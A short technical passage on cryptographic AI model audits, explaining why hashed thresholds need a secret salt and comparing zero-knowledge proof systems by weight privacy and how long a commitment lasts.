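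Hashes can reveal secrets if the secret has few possible values. A threshold with two decimal places has only 101 possible values between 0 and 1, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matched the manifest. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the threshold before hashing it and giving that string only to the auditor.

*ZKTorch* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs let a company show that a model passed an audit without revealing its weights. Not every fast proof system keeps the weights private. Sable would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends the current version for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches. With 24 requests in each batch, a company proving a billion verdicts a day would use up a commitment in under half an hour, while an auditor sampling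 3,000 a day could rely on one for about 15 years.
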